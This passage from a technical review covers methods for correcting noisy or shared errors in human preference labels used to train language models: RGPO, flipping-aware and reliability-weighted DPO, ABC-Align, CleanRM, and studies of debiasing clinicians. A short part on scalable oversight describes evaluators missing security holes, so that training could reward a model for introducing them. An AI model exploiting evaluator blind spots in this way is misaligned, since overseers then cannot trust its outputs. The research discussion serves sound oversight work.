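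RGPO then reduces each rater's table to one reliability score, the average of the entries for correct labels. For our lenient rater, with only two labels, the score would be (95% + 40%)/2, or 67.5%. A strict rater who approves 40% of good answers and 5% of bad ones would get the same score, though the two make opposite mistakes. RGPO still uses the full tables, which show the direction of each rater's mistakes, to help decide which answer is better. It doesn't use that information in the next step, when it sets how much each pair counts in training.

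In that step, the method measures how strongly the reliable raters agree. With equally reliable raters and the paper's standard settings, a pair gets a weight of 0.88 if the raters are unanimous and 0.51 if they split 3 to 2. Plain DPO gives both pairs the same weight once the votes are reduced to a single label.

Huang and colleagues write that the scores account for difficulty, so a rater with many ambiguous pairs isn't penalized unfairly. That seems overstated, because the model can label an ambiguous pair a tie but otherwise has no term for difficulty. A rater who is given harder pairs will therefore look less reliable.

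They tested RGPO on two collections of human judgments about helpfulness. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs and 227 raters, some of them experts. The part of HelpSteer2 they used has 11,824 pairs. The table shows how often the trained models' answers beat those of older versions of GPT-4 on two automatic benchmarks:

| Training data and model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: with RGPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: with RGPO |
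|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama 3 8B | 35.6% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| MultiPref, Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8% | 52.0% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3 8B | 28.8% | 31.8% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen2.5 7B | 44.3% | 46.4% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

The AlpacaEval figures adjust for answer length. Most of the gains are 1 to 3 percentage points, and one result got worse. On HelpSteer2, plain DPO left Llama slightly worse than before any preference training (30.3% and 36.9%), and RGPO brought it roughly back to its starting level. Gains were larger for SimPO, a variant of DPO that was unstable on these data.

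Most of RGPO's improvement came from the estimated labels. For Llama on MultiPref, RGPO scored 35.8% and 42.5% without those labels, about the same as plain DPO or worse. It scored 37.5% and 45.4% without the weights.

Some of the benefit may come from leaving out doubtful pairs. Simple voting labelled 12% of the MultiPref pairs as ties, whereas RGPO labelled 29% as ties and dropped them. When Huang and colleagues instead dropped the pairs on which raters had reported the least confidence, plain DPO's scores rose to 36.1% and 45.2%. That was about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard but a much smaller share of its gain on AlpacaEval.

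The reliability scores are hard to interpret. The average on MultiPref was 0.65, and the few raters below 0.4 had mostly judged very few pairs, so their low scores probably reflect too little data rather than poor judgment. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each judgment's position in the record, from first to sixth, as if it were one person. Scores for these positions ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, but a low score for the fifth position can't be attributed to any particular rater.

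Neither collection has a reference standard. Better benchmark results suggest that RGPO's labels were more useful for training, but they don't show that the labels were more often correct. If most raters had preferred a fluent wrong answer, the method would have counted the raters who disagreed as less reliable.

### A flip rate for each pair

Other methods leave the raters out and ask which pairs of answers are likely to have a wrong label. In flipping-aware DPO, which Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, propose, the probability of the recorded label is

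(1 − e)P + e(1 − P)

P is the Bradley-Terry probability of that label without any flips. The formula is the one for symmetric noise, except that e now differs between pairs. A logistic regression predicts e from three kinds of feature:

- **Length:** the average length of the two answers and the absolute difference between them.
- **Predictability:** how probable the language model finds the two answers, again as an average and an absolute difference.
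- **Reward:** the average of the two scores and the absolute difference between them.

Xu and colleagues chose these because long or convoluted answers are harder to judge, and because a small difference in reward suggests a close call.

A different e changes how hard each label pushes on the scores. The table uses the same measure as the earlier comparison of plain, conservative and robust DPO:

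| Current gap in favour of the chosen answer | e = 0 | e = 0.2 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.12 |

When e is 0, the method is plain DPO. At 0.2, a label that strongly contradicts the current scores barely changes them, whereas robust DPO would change them more than plain DPO does. At 0.5 the method ignores the label, and above 0.5 it trains toward the opposite label.

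Training alternates between fitting the flip rates with the language model fixed and fitting the language model with the flip rates fixed. Xu and colleagues prove that the method learns the same preferences as it would from clean labels if the flip rates are correct, and that it learns the correct flip rates if the preferences are correct. Neither proof covers the real situation, in which both start out uncertain. The order of training matters a great deal in practice. With 20% of labels flipped, a warm-up phase for the flip model raised accuracy on one dataset from 77–85% to 97–99%.

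### Why these features miss a pull towards longer answers

All the features stay the same when the two answers swap places. This makes sense for measuring how hard a pair is to judge, because a pair is equally hard whichever answer comes first. But it means the method can't represent a directional error.

Two pairs of answers might each contain one of 100 words and one of 300, with the longer answer better in the first pair and the shorter one better in the second. Both pairs have an average length of 200 words and a difference of 200 words, so if their other features match, the method has to give them the same flip rate. But if raters are drawn to length, 10% of them might choose wrongly in the first pair and 60% in the second.

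If such pairs are equally common, the method might estimate a flip rate of 35%, the average. In the second pair, 40% of the labels favour the better answer. Correcting for a 35% flip rate changes this to (0.40 − 0.35)/0.30, or 17%, and widens the score gap in favour of the worse answer from 0.4 to 1.6. The method correctly estimates that errors are common when answers differ greatly in length, but correcting for them at the average rate makes the result for the second pair worse.

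A model could represent the pull toward longer answers with two flip rates for each pair, one for when the true preference is for the shorter answer and one for when it is for the longer. This amounts to a confusion matrix whose labels are "shorter" and "longer", and it would allow an error rate of 60% in one direction and 10% in the other. The two rates would be hard to estimate, since people who really do find longer answers more useful would produce similar labels.

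Xu and colleagues also address a different kind of error, because they attribute noise mainly to "external factors rather than inherent errors in human decisions", such as distraction or someone tampering with the labels. The medical student who is sure that a collapsed lung is a pulled muscle isn't distracted, and nobody has tampered with the label, so their model would count the student's choice as the true preference.

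Their tests match this view of noise. They generated a random rule based on the features and flipped every pair for which the rule gave a flip probability above 0.8. The next table shows how often Pythia, a model with 1 billion parameters, then ranked unaltered pairs correctly after training on UltraFeedback:

| Labels flipped | Plain DPO | Robust DPO | Flipping-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
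| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

Flipping-aware DPO did almost as well with 40% of labels flipped as with none. A fixed rule determined which labels were flipped, which makes this result less surprising, because a method that learns the rule can flip them back. The researchers made the task harder by giving the method only the length features. But the rule did not depend on the order of the answers, so the test included no bias towards long answers or any other kind of answer.

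The first row, with no added errors, is closer to ordinary use. There, flipping-aware DPO ranked more pairs correctly than plain DPO, but its written answers were no better. They beat the starting model's answers 66.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for plain DPO.

### A weight for each label

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, do without features. Each label i has its own weight, w, between 0 and 1, and the probability of the recorded label is

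wP + (1 − w)(1 − P)

A weight of 1 gives plain DPO, a weight of ½ makes the label uninformative, and a weight of 0 reverses the label. The formula is the same as in Crowd-BT, but with one reliability per label instead of one per rater.

Without a constraint, the method could adjust the weights to treat any label as an error, so it adds a penalty for every weight below 1. A label keeps its full weight if the model's current scores agree with it or contradict it only mildly. Beyond a cut-off, the weight falls as the contradiction grows. The penalty stops growing once the weight is low enough, so some settings of the method can reverse a label completely.

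In Luo and colleagues' language-model experiment, the cut-off was 0.85 times the typical spread of the score gaps. If the scores contradict a label by twice that spread, its weight drops to 0.66 in the first round. With these settings, no weight can settle below 0.54, equivalent to a flip rate of 46%, so the method can greatly reduce a suspicious label's influence but never reverse the label.

The researchers first ran simulations in which they knew the true preferences. In one set they flipped labels at random. In another, they made flips more likely the higher a comparison scored on a feature unrelated to quality, which is the nearest any of these papers comes to a rater's misleading cue. They measured the angle between the learned direction of preference and the true one, because the direction determines how the model ranks answers. The table gives the average angles for the second set,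 with lopsided distributions for the features:

| Labels flipped | Plain DPO | Reliability-weighted DPO | Training on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16° | 14° | 9° |
| 20% | 24° | 22° | 9° |
| 30% | 37° | 36° | 9° |
| 40% | 58° | 59° | 9° |

Reliability-weighted DPO had the smallest average error of the methods tested, but at best it removed only a small part of the damage. When 40% of labels were flipped, no method recovered the right direction.

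Random flips were easier to handle because they mainly shrink the scores, and reliability weighting restored most of the scale. With this weighting, the average relative error, which also counts errors in scale, fell to 0.38 from 0.63 with plain DPO. A model with a single flip rate did nearly as well, at 0.39, as expected when flips are random.

### Flips in close calls

The method is best at detecting blatant mistakes. When Luo and colleagues flipped labels only on pairs with a true score gap of at least 3.5, it flagged 95% of the flips and fewer than 1% of the correct labels. When they included pairs with gaps as small as 1.5, it flagged 70% of the flips.

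No method can avoid this decline, because raters sometimes choose the worse of two similar answers even when nobody has tampered with the label. Luo and colleagues calculate the limit for an ideal detective who knows the true scores, sees one label per pair, and knows that half of all labels have been reversed. The chance of misjudging whether a given label is reversed is

1 / (1 + exp(gap))

The chance of misjudging a pair is 50% for a gap of 0, 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. If all 10,000 pairs in a dataset had a gap of 3, the detective would still misjudge about 470. For the detective to get every pair right, the gaps would have to grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs, to more than 9 for 10,000 pairs.

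When fewer labels are reversed, a label that contradicts the true gap is less likely to be one of them. If 10% of labels are reversed, the chance is 23% for a label that contradicts a gap of 1 and 69% for one that contradicts a gap of 3. The true gap in the chest-pain example was 1, so anyone looking for reversed labels would do best to leave a wrong label there unchanged.

A real method also has to learn the scores from the same labels it is checking. Luo and colleagues point out that even a minority of wrong labels can make the method fail if they follow a consistent pattern. Training starts with plain DPO, which learns part of the pattern, and after that the scores agree with many of the wrong labels. If raters' preference for calm answers has already pushed the score for the pulled-muscle answer above the score for the collapsed-lung answer, the labels from the few raters who chose correctly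 will look suspicious.

For the language-model test, the team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and flipped labels at random. An automatic judge compared its answers with those of plain DPO trained on the unflipped labels, so 50% means equally good:

| Labels flipped | Plain DPO | Robust DPO | Reliability-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | Not tested | 52.8% |
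| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 55.1% |

These strong results probably don't come mainly from finding the wrong labels. The method flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, and at least half of its flags were on correct labels. It also beat plain DPO with no labels flipped. With 30% of labels flipped, it ranked 61% of unaltered test pairs correctly, compared with 65% for plain DPO, even though the judge much preferred its answers. Giving less weight to labels that the model strongly contradicts may help for some other reason, such as making training more stable.

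*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the model's current scores to classify each label as correct, flipped or a tie. It reinforces correct labels, reverses flipped ones and discourages a large score gap for ties. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, it did about as well as reliability weighting, averaging 54.0% over the three flip rates against 54.1%.

The two teams disagree about whether the method finds the flipped labels. Cho and colleagues report that, with 20% of labels flipped, the method gives a flipped label a higher flip weight than an unflipped one about 73% of the time. Luo and colleagues found that its corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance. The two teams used different measures, so both findings could be correct. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may be misleading when the model and its starting version share systematic errors, which is likely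 if both learned from people with the same misconceptions.

### Whether the tests used human errors

The researchers introduced most of the errors in these experiments. Xu's team flipped labels by a rule, Luo's team flipped them at random or by a feature, and Cho's team swapped a random share. Injecting errors makes it clear which labels are wrong, but the errors then have whatever pattern the researchers give them. Random flips don't favor one direction, and they don't make raters agree on a wrong answer. In UltraFeedback, the original labels were also an AI model's judgments, not human ones.

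Two of the tests did use human judgments. RGPO trained on them throughout, and Cho and colleagues checked their method against MultiPref. Their method gave ties a weight of 0.081 on pairs where raters were unanimous, 0.090 where they were divided and 0.100 where most of them saw a tie. The difference is in the right direction but small. Both tests concern disagreement between raters, and neither could show what happens when raters agree on the wrong answer. None of the methods was tested on human preference labels checked against a reference standard, so the results don't show how well the methods would handle errors like those of the Munich students.

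The table below shows which kinds of error each model can represent. Estimating those errors is harder than representing them. Even a model that can represent an error may fail to detect it when most raters share it, because the ratings contain no evidence that the majority is wrong.

| Model | Case-dependent error | Directional error | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise with Bradley-Terry | Only through the score gap | No | No |
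| Confusion matrix for each rater | Only through the correct label | Yes, if the labels describe kinds of answer | Only if it affects every case with the same correct label |
| Signal detection | Only through the correct label | Yes, as a shifted threshold | Only if raters have similar thresholds |
| GLAD | Yes, as difficulty | No | No, because skilled raters are usually right on every case |
| Crowd-BT | Only through the score gap | No | No |
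| RGPO | Only through the correct label, including ties | Only towards the first or second answer, and not in the reliability score | Only if it follows the order of the answers or the use of ties |
| Flipping-aware DPO | Yes, if the features predict it | No, because the features ignore order | Only if it depends on difficulty and not on the kind of answer |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | Yes | Yes, one label at a time | Yes in principle, but it finds only labels that contradict the learned scores |

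## What ratings alone cannot reveal, and what a small set of checked answers adds

When raters share a pull towards the familiar diagnosis, 38% of them choose the answer that names a collapsed lung. A developer who sees only the labels could explain that figure in two ways:

| Explanation | True gap in favour of the collapsed lung | Shared pull | Gap that raters perceive | Raters who choose the collapsed lung |
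|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters are misled | 1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Raters are right | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 38% |

Both explanations give every label the same probability, so we cannot tell them apart however many labels we collect. With a million labels, we could tell that the perceived gap is very close to −0.5, but not how much of it is error. The sum of the true gap and the pull is identifiable, meaning enough data would determine it, but the two parts are not identifiable separately.

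If raters' bias follows a feature of the answers, labels on other pairs don't help separate that bias from real quality. Suppose a reward model learns that calmness adds 0.9 points to an answer's score. Calmness may really make answers that much better for users, who often have minor complaints, or it may add nothing and raters overrate every calm answer by 0.9 points.

The labels also may not show which raters feel the pull. In the earlier example, half the raters feel a pull of 3 points and the rest feel none, but the labels would look the same if every rater felt a pull of 1.3 points. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that comparisons between two answers can't reveal hidden groups of raters, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. Those rankings would still show only that the groups differ, not which group is right.

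### Why agreement can't settle it

Dawid and Skene's method can estimate raters' accuracy without any known correct answers only because it assumes that raters err independently among cases with the same correct answer. If that is true, raters who keep agreeing are probably right, since independent mistakes would seldom coincide.

A shared error breaks this assumption. Imagine that four generalists and a specialist each rate 100 pairs. The specialist is always right. The generalists are right on 80 pairs, but the same cue misleads all four on the other 20. The method takes the majority's answers as correct:

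| Rater | Real accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each generalist | 80% | 100% |
| Specialist | 100% | 80% |

The estimates are reversed, and the method would assign them very high confidence. If the majority is right, one person has made 20 mistakes, but if the specialist is right, four people have made 20 each, which a model that assumes independence treats as 80 unrelated errors. Under that model, the labels are about 10⁶⁵ times less probable if the specialist is right, which is the true explanation, than if the majority is. Each additional generalist who follows the same cue makes the true explanation look even less probable.

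A model that allowed for shared errors would give less confident estimates, but the ratings still couldn't show whether the four generalists had shared a mistake or the specialist had made 20 mistakes, because both explanations fit the same data.

### Behaviour, preferences and irrationality

The same problem arises whenever someone tries to infer what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine a program that can already predict everything a person will do and must work out the person's preferences. They divide the person into a reward, which scores outcomes, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any reward, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour. Watching the person in more situations doesn't remove this ambiguity.

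Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that three absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. For a rater who picks the pulled-muscle answer, they would be:

- The rater wanted exactly this choice and chose perfectly.
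- The rater wanted the opposite and chose as badly as possible.
- The rater wanted nothing and simply behaves this way.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these three contain almost nothing more. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't even let us distinguish a sensible reward from its negative. If we reverse everything the person wants and also reverse how the planner uses it, the behaviour stays the same and the program describing it is hardly any longer. So the explanation that a rater wants patients to recover and usually chooses well is about as simple as the explanation that the rater wants them to suffer and usually chooses badly.

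Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much those people would pay for goods. A full account of that bias would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

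Yet people judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Someone who sees a man run after a departing bus doesn't conclude that he wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and they hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, will be sufficient. In the chest-pain example, assuming that raters want the user to recover would help a great deal, because an X-ray could then show that they had chosen wrongly. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns inference from behaviour alone.

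### Modelling what raters believe

Another modest assumption is about what people believed when they gave their feedback. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew this could interpret their approval as support for grasping the ball, not for hovering near it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) turns this idea into a mathematical theory.

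In their theory, each output has features, and people attach a value to each feature. An evaluator's score is the sum of these values, each multiplied by how strongly the evaluator *believes* the feature is present. The output's real worth uses the features that are actually there. One of their examples is a reviewer who misses a security hole in a piece of code. In this simplified version, the reviewer gives working code 2 points and takes off 5 for a security hole:

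| Code, all of it working | What the reviewer believes | Reviewer's score | Real worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a hole that the reviewer misses | No hole | 2 | −3 |
| Contains a hole that the reviewer notices | A hole | −3 | −3 |

The first score shows only that working code is worth 2. It is consistent with any value for security holes, including a positive one, so a developer might end up training a model to introduce them. The second score shows that a hole is worth −3 − 2 = −5. The developer can then correct the first score to −3, even though the reviewer never found that hole.

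Lang and Forré prove that the inference works if the real features of every possible output are a weighted sum of the features that evaluators believed they saw. Evaluators can therefore miss some flaws, but they have to notice each kind of flaw at least some of the time. If the developer knows that a rater thinks a pulled muscle is the correct diagnosis, the rater's vote for it could even be evidence that the rater values a correct diagnosis.

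Finding out what raters believe and what the answers really contain is difficult. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a very capable language model to identify the answers' real features. To identify the raters' beliefs, they would use a version of the model that misses what people miss, perhaps an earlier training checkpoint or the same model instructed to think like a typical evaluator. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and haven't tested it. A model instructed this way may answer like a typical evaluator but still represent the truth internally. If developers already had a model that reliably recognized a collapsed lung from the conversation, they would depend much less on the raters.

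### What 200 checked pairs show

A checked set is a small sample of rated items whose correct labels come from a reference standard. Suppose a developer draws 200 chest-pain pairs at random, each with one preference label, and finds that 76 labels (38%) are correct. The standard error is √(0.38 × 0.62 / 200), or 3.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 45%. This is entirely below 50%, so most labels on this kind of case are wrong.

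With an observed accuracy of 38%, about 63 checks would be enough to exclude 50%. At 45%, it would take about 380. The sample must include pairs on which all the raters agreed as well as disputed ones, because unanimous mistakes can't be detected from the ratings alone.

The checks rule out the explanation that the raters are right. They don't show that the true gap is 1, because a scan can establish which diagnosis is correct but not how much better one answer is than the other. They also don't settle what to do with the thousands of unchecked labels. Reversing every label on chest pain would correct the 62% that are wrong but make the other 38% wrong.

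### Using the checks to correct the other labels

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, combines many cheap labels with a few trusted ones. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to training language models.

To see how the basic method works, imagine that a developer wants to know how often the calmer of two answers is better:

| Pairs | Raters prefer the calmer answer | Calmer answer is really better |
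|---|---|---|
| 10,000 unchecked | 62% | Unknown |
| 200 checked | 60% | 50% |

On the checked pairs, the raters overstate the figure by 10 percentage points, so subtracting 10 from 62 gives a corrected estimate of 52%. If the raters were wrong on 28 of the 200 checked pairs, 24 times in favour of the calmer answer and 4 times against it, the margin of error is about 5 points. The checked pairs alone would give 50% with a margin of 7 points, and the developer would need about 370 of them to match the precision of the combined estimate. This gain in precision shrinks as the raters' labels become less informative about the truth, and it can disappear.

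In training, the quantity to correct is the gradient, the adjustment that a batch of labels makes to the model:

corrected gradient = G(checked pairs, true labels) + λ × [G(unchecked pairs, rater labels) − G(checked pairs, rater labels)]

Here G is the average gradient for the pairs and labels in brackets, and λ sets how heavily the method uses the cheap labels. If both sets of pairs are random samples from the same source, the part in square brackets averages to zero whatever mistakes the raters make, so their shared errors cancel on average.

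This correction has a price. Because the true labels always get full weight, their chance variation stays in the gradient however many cheap labels the developer adds. ABC-Align reduces this variation by accepting some bias. It gives the true labels a weight a, and a fraction 1 − a of the cheap labels' bias remains. With unlimited cheap labels, the best weight is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the bias in the cheap labels' gradient, n is the number of checked examples in the batch, and S is the variance in their gradients that the cheap labels can't predict. If B² is 0.01 and S is 1, the best weight is 0.33 with 50 checked examples and 0.91 with 1,000. With only 50, the expected squared error is 0.0067, compared with 0.02 for the best unbiased method. Nobody knows B and S in advance, so the method adjusts its weights as training goes on.

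### How ABC-Align performed

In Frankel and colleagues' main experiments, an AI model, the "teacher", supplies the cheap labels, and people's preferences count as the truth. To correct raters' errors, a developer would instead use the raters' judgments as the cheap labels and a reference standard as the truth. The mathematics would be the same, but Frankel and colleagues didn't test that use.

Most of their teachers were simulated by reversing labels at random. One test was closer to the problem of shared error, because it used real reward models as teachers, whose mistakes depended on an answer's length and formatting. The team trained a reward model on Skywork, a collection of 80,000 preference pairs, with people's labels for 5% of the pairs and the teacher's for the rest. The table shows how often it then agreed with people on new pairs:

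| Teacher's agreement with people | People's labels only | Both, uncorrected | Earlier prediction-powered method | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The correction improved most on simply mixing the labels when the teacher was poor. The 71% in the last row is puzzling, though, because that teacher was an untrained model whose choices agreed with people's no more often than chance. Frankel and colleagues explain that the method falls back on people's labels in such cases. That should give about 66%, so something other than the information in the teacher's labels may have contributed.

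ABC-Align also did best when the team trained language models directly. With DPO and a teacher whose labels were wrong 10% of the time, it ranked 72% of new pairs correctly using people's labels for 5% of the data. Training on people's labels alone reached 68%, even with labels for 30% of the data. In a test on school mathematics, the trusted signal came from an automatic check of the answers, so this experiment has the most convincing reference standard. With that check on 5% of the training problems, the model trained with ABC-Align solved 72% of new problems, 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than with the earlier prediction-powered method.

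### Estimating two flip rates for every answer

In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the checked set to learn where raters go wrong when they approve or reject single answers. For each answer, a small network predicts two flip rates: μ, the chance that raters would reject it if it were good, and ν, the chance that they would approve it if it were bad. The method can therefore represent errors that depend on the case and lean in one direction. Pan and colleagues point out that ratings alone generally can't determine these rates.

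Given the two rates, the method replaces each rating r (1 for approval, 0 for rejection) with an estimate of the true label:

estimate = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

The lenient rater from the previous section rejected 5% of good answers and approved 60% of bad ones. An approval from this rater becomes 1.14 and a rejection becomes −1.71. Neither is a possible label, but they average 1 for good answers (0.95 × 1.14 − 0.05 × 1.71) and 0 for bad ones (0.60 × 1.14 − 0.40 × 1.71).

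To find the flip rates, CleanRM matches the estimated labels of unchecked answers with the labels of checked ones. Each match has a penalty, which is higher if the labels differ or the texts are dissimilar. Optimal transport, a technique for matching two collections, finds the lowest total penalty, and the network adjusts its flip rates to reduce that total. If raters approve most answers of some kind but the similar checked answers are mostly bad, the network can lower the penalty by raising ν for that kind. The reward model then trains with the corrected loss from robust DPO, using μ and ν in place of a single rate.

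CleanRM's proofs require μ + ν to be below 1 for every answer, which means raters must be more likely to approve an answer if it is good than if it is bad. The lenient rater meets this condition, with a total of 0.65, despite approving most bad answers. But if raters favored bad answers about chest pain, approving 62% of them and only 38% of good ones, the total would be 1.24. The formula could handle this by counting an approval as evidence against the answer, but the proofs don't cover that case.

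Pan and colleagues tested the method on three public collections. They kept 5% of the training labels as the checked set and reversed some of the others, with a probability that depended on the answer. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the unaltered test labels that each reward model explained. A negative value is worse than always guessing the average:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
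|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| CleanRM with one symmetric flip rate | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| TrainRef, the best earlier method | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Replacing the single flip rate with two for each answer accounts for more than half of the improvement on UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, and a little under half on HelpSteer. This supports the view that the noise is not symmetric. CleanRM's lead over TrainRef is smaller, and several other methods had a lower average absolute error than CleanRM. The better reward models also produced safer language models. On HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.79 after training with CleanRM, 0.75 with TrainRef and 0.67 without correction.

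Even a small checked set can be a lot of work. HelpSteer has about 37,000 rated answers, so 5% of them is roughly 1,800. Pan and colleagues found on UltraFeedback that the benefit levelled off at about 60% of their checked set. For HelpSteer, that would be about 1,100 answers, which would still take a panel of specialists a long time to check.

### Who checks the checkers

Both methods treat the checked labels as correct, so any error in them carries over into the result. In the earlier example, the calmer answer was better in 50% of the checked pairs. If the checkers had wrongly favoured it in another 16 of the 200, that figure would be 58%, and the final estimate would rise from 52% to 60%. Checking more pairs with the same panel would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

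The experiments don't test this weakness. Pan and colleagues' "clean" labels were the collections' original ratings, and those in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4. Their results show that CleanRM can recover the original ratings after someone has corrupted them, but not that those ratings were right.

Expert judgments are therefore not automatically a reference standard. If specialists read the same two answers as the raters, the same confident tone may sway them. A scan or the later course of an illness is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how the answers are written. Developers could build part of a checked set from real cases with a confirmed diagnosis, although these cases would tend to come from patients whose doctors ordered a scan.

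### Rare cases and new prompts

A random sample contains few rare cases. Suppose that emergencies make up 10% of the pairs, and that raters are right on 38% of those and 90% of the rest. Their overall accuracy is 85%, which looks reassuring. A random checked set of 200 would contain about 20 emergencies, so the 95% interval for accuracy on emergencies would run from roughly 17% to 59%. The developer would have to check about 2,000 random pairs to get 200 emergencies. Sampling emergencies on purpose would require far fewer checks, but the developer would first have to suspect that raters get them wrong.

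CleanRM needs still more from its checked set, because the proof that it finds the right flip rates assumes that every unchecked answer has both good and bad checked answers close to it. For a rare disease, there may be no checked answers close by. Even for common diseases, one of the two kinds may be missing, because very similar answers to the same question tend to be all right or all wrong when facts determine which answers are correct.

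Corrections can also fail on new prompts. Prediction-powered training relies on the checked and unchecked pairs coming from the same source to cancel the raters' bias. If raters favour calm answers by 10 percentage points too much on the checked prompts but by 25 on a new set, subtracting 10 leaves an error of 15 points. Training itself can cause such a shift, because the language model starts to write answers unlike those in the checked set.

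In the mathematics test, Frankel and colleagues dealt with this by applying the automatic check to newly written answers at every step of training. This takes little effort when a program can compare a number with the solution. For answers about chest pain, someone would have to keep determining the correct diagnosis, or at least which answers gave it, throughout training.

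## Whether changing the raters or the rating procedure reduces shared error

A developer could try to collect better labels rather than correct them afterwards, by training the raters, choosing different raters or giving them help. Each remedy assumes a particular cause of error. Teaching raters to watch for their own biases should help if they know enough but think carelessly. If they lack the knowledge, they will probably reach the same wrong answer more slowly. Researchers have tried most of these remedies on clinicians, and a few on people who check AI answers.

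### Teaching people to think more carefully

A cognitive forcing strategy is a habit of stopping to check for a particular bias before settling on a diagnosis. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, taught it to final-year medical students in a 90-minute seminar. The students learned to guard against two mistakes: stopping at one diagnosis when the patient has two, and choosing a common disease over a rarer one because it comes to mind more easily. About three weeks later, 145 trained students and 46 untrained ones diagnosed test cases from X-rays and electrocardiograms:

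| What the students did | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Named a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found the uncommon correct diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The study could easily have missed a small benefit, because it was likely to detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. The team trained the first eight groups of students to come through the department and left the next three untrained, rather than assigning students at random. Geoffrey Norman, who attributes much apparent bias to missing knowledge, was one of the researchers.

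Sherbino and colleagues suggest that students may already reason slowly and deliberately, so a reminder to do so adds nothing. If so, experienced doctors would have more to gain. O'Sullivan and Schofield's *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (2019) reports a randomized trial whose participants ranged from medical students to senior physicians. According to a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, these participants didn't become more accurate either, although they believed the tool had worked. Participants' beliefs are a poor measure of whether such training works. Yamashita and colleagues found that 83 Japanese students were slightly more convinced after a lecture on diagnostic error that learning about error would improve their clinical skills, but nobody tested whether it had.

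*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one trial that did find a benefit. In this experiment by Jenkins, mental health professionals learned about biases and ways to counter them, and then made fewer errors on written cases about bipolar disorder in children. The cases were designed to provoke the errors that the training covered.

Structured reflection has a better record. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes the usual procedure, developed by Silvia Mamede and colleagues. The clinician writes down a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that contradict it, and those that should be present but aren't. The clinician does the same for some alternatives before making a final choice. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* reports odds ratios for diagnostic accuracy of 2.31 for first-year residents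 and 2.03 for second-year residents. With an odds ratio of 2, accuracy would rise from 50% to 67%.

Students seem to gain less. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, randomly assigned 186 students to diagnose four written cases by first impression or by reflecting on either two or six alternatives:

| Instructions | First diagnosis correct | Final diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list |
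|---|---|---|---|
| First impression only | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Reflect on two alternatives | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| Reflect on six alternatives | 45% | 41% | 72% |

The differences in final accuracy could be due to chance, but reflection didn't help. Students who reflected changed their diagnosis in 70 cases, 40 of them from a correct one to a wrong one.

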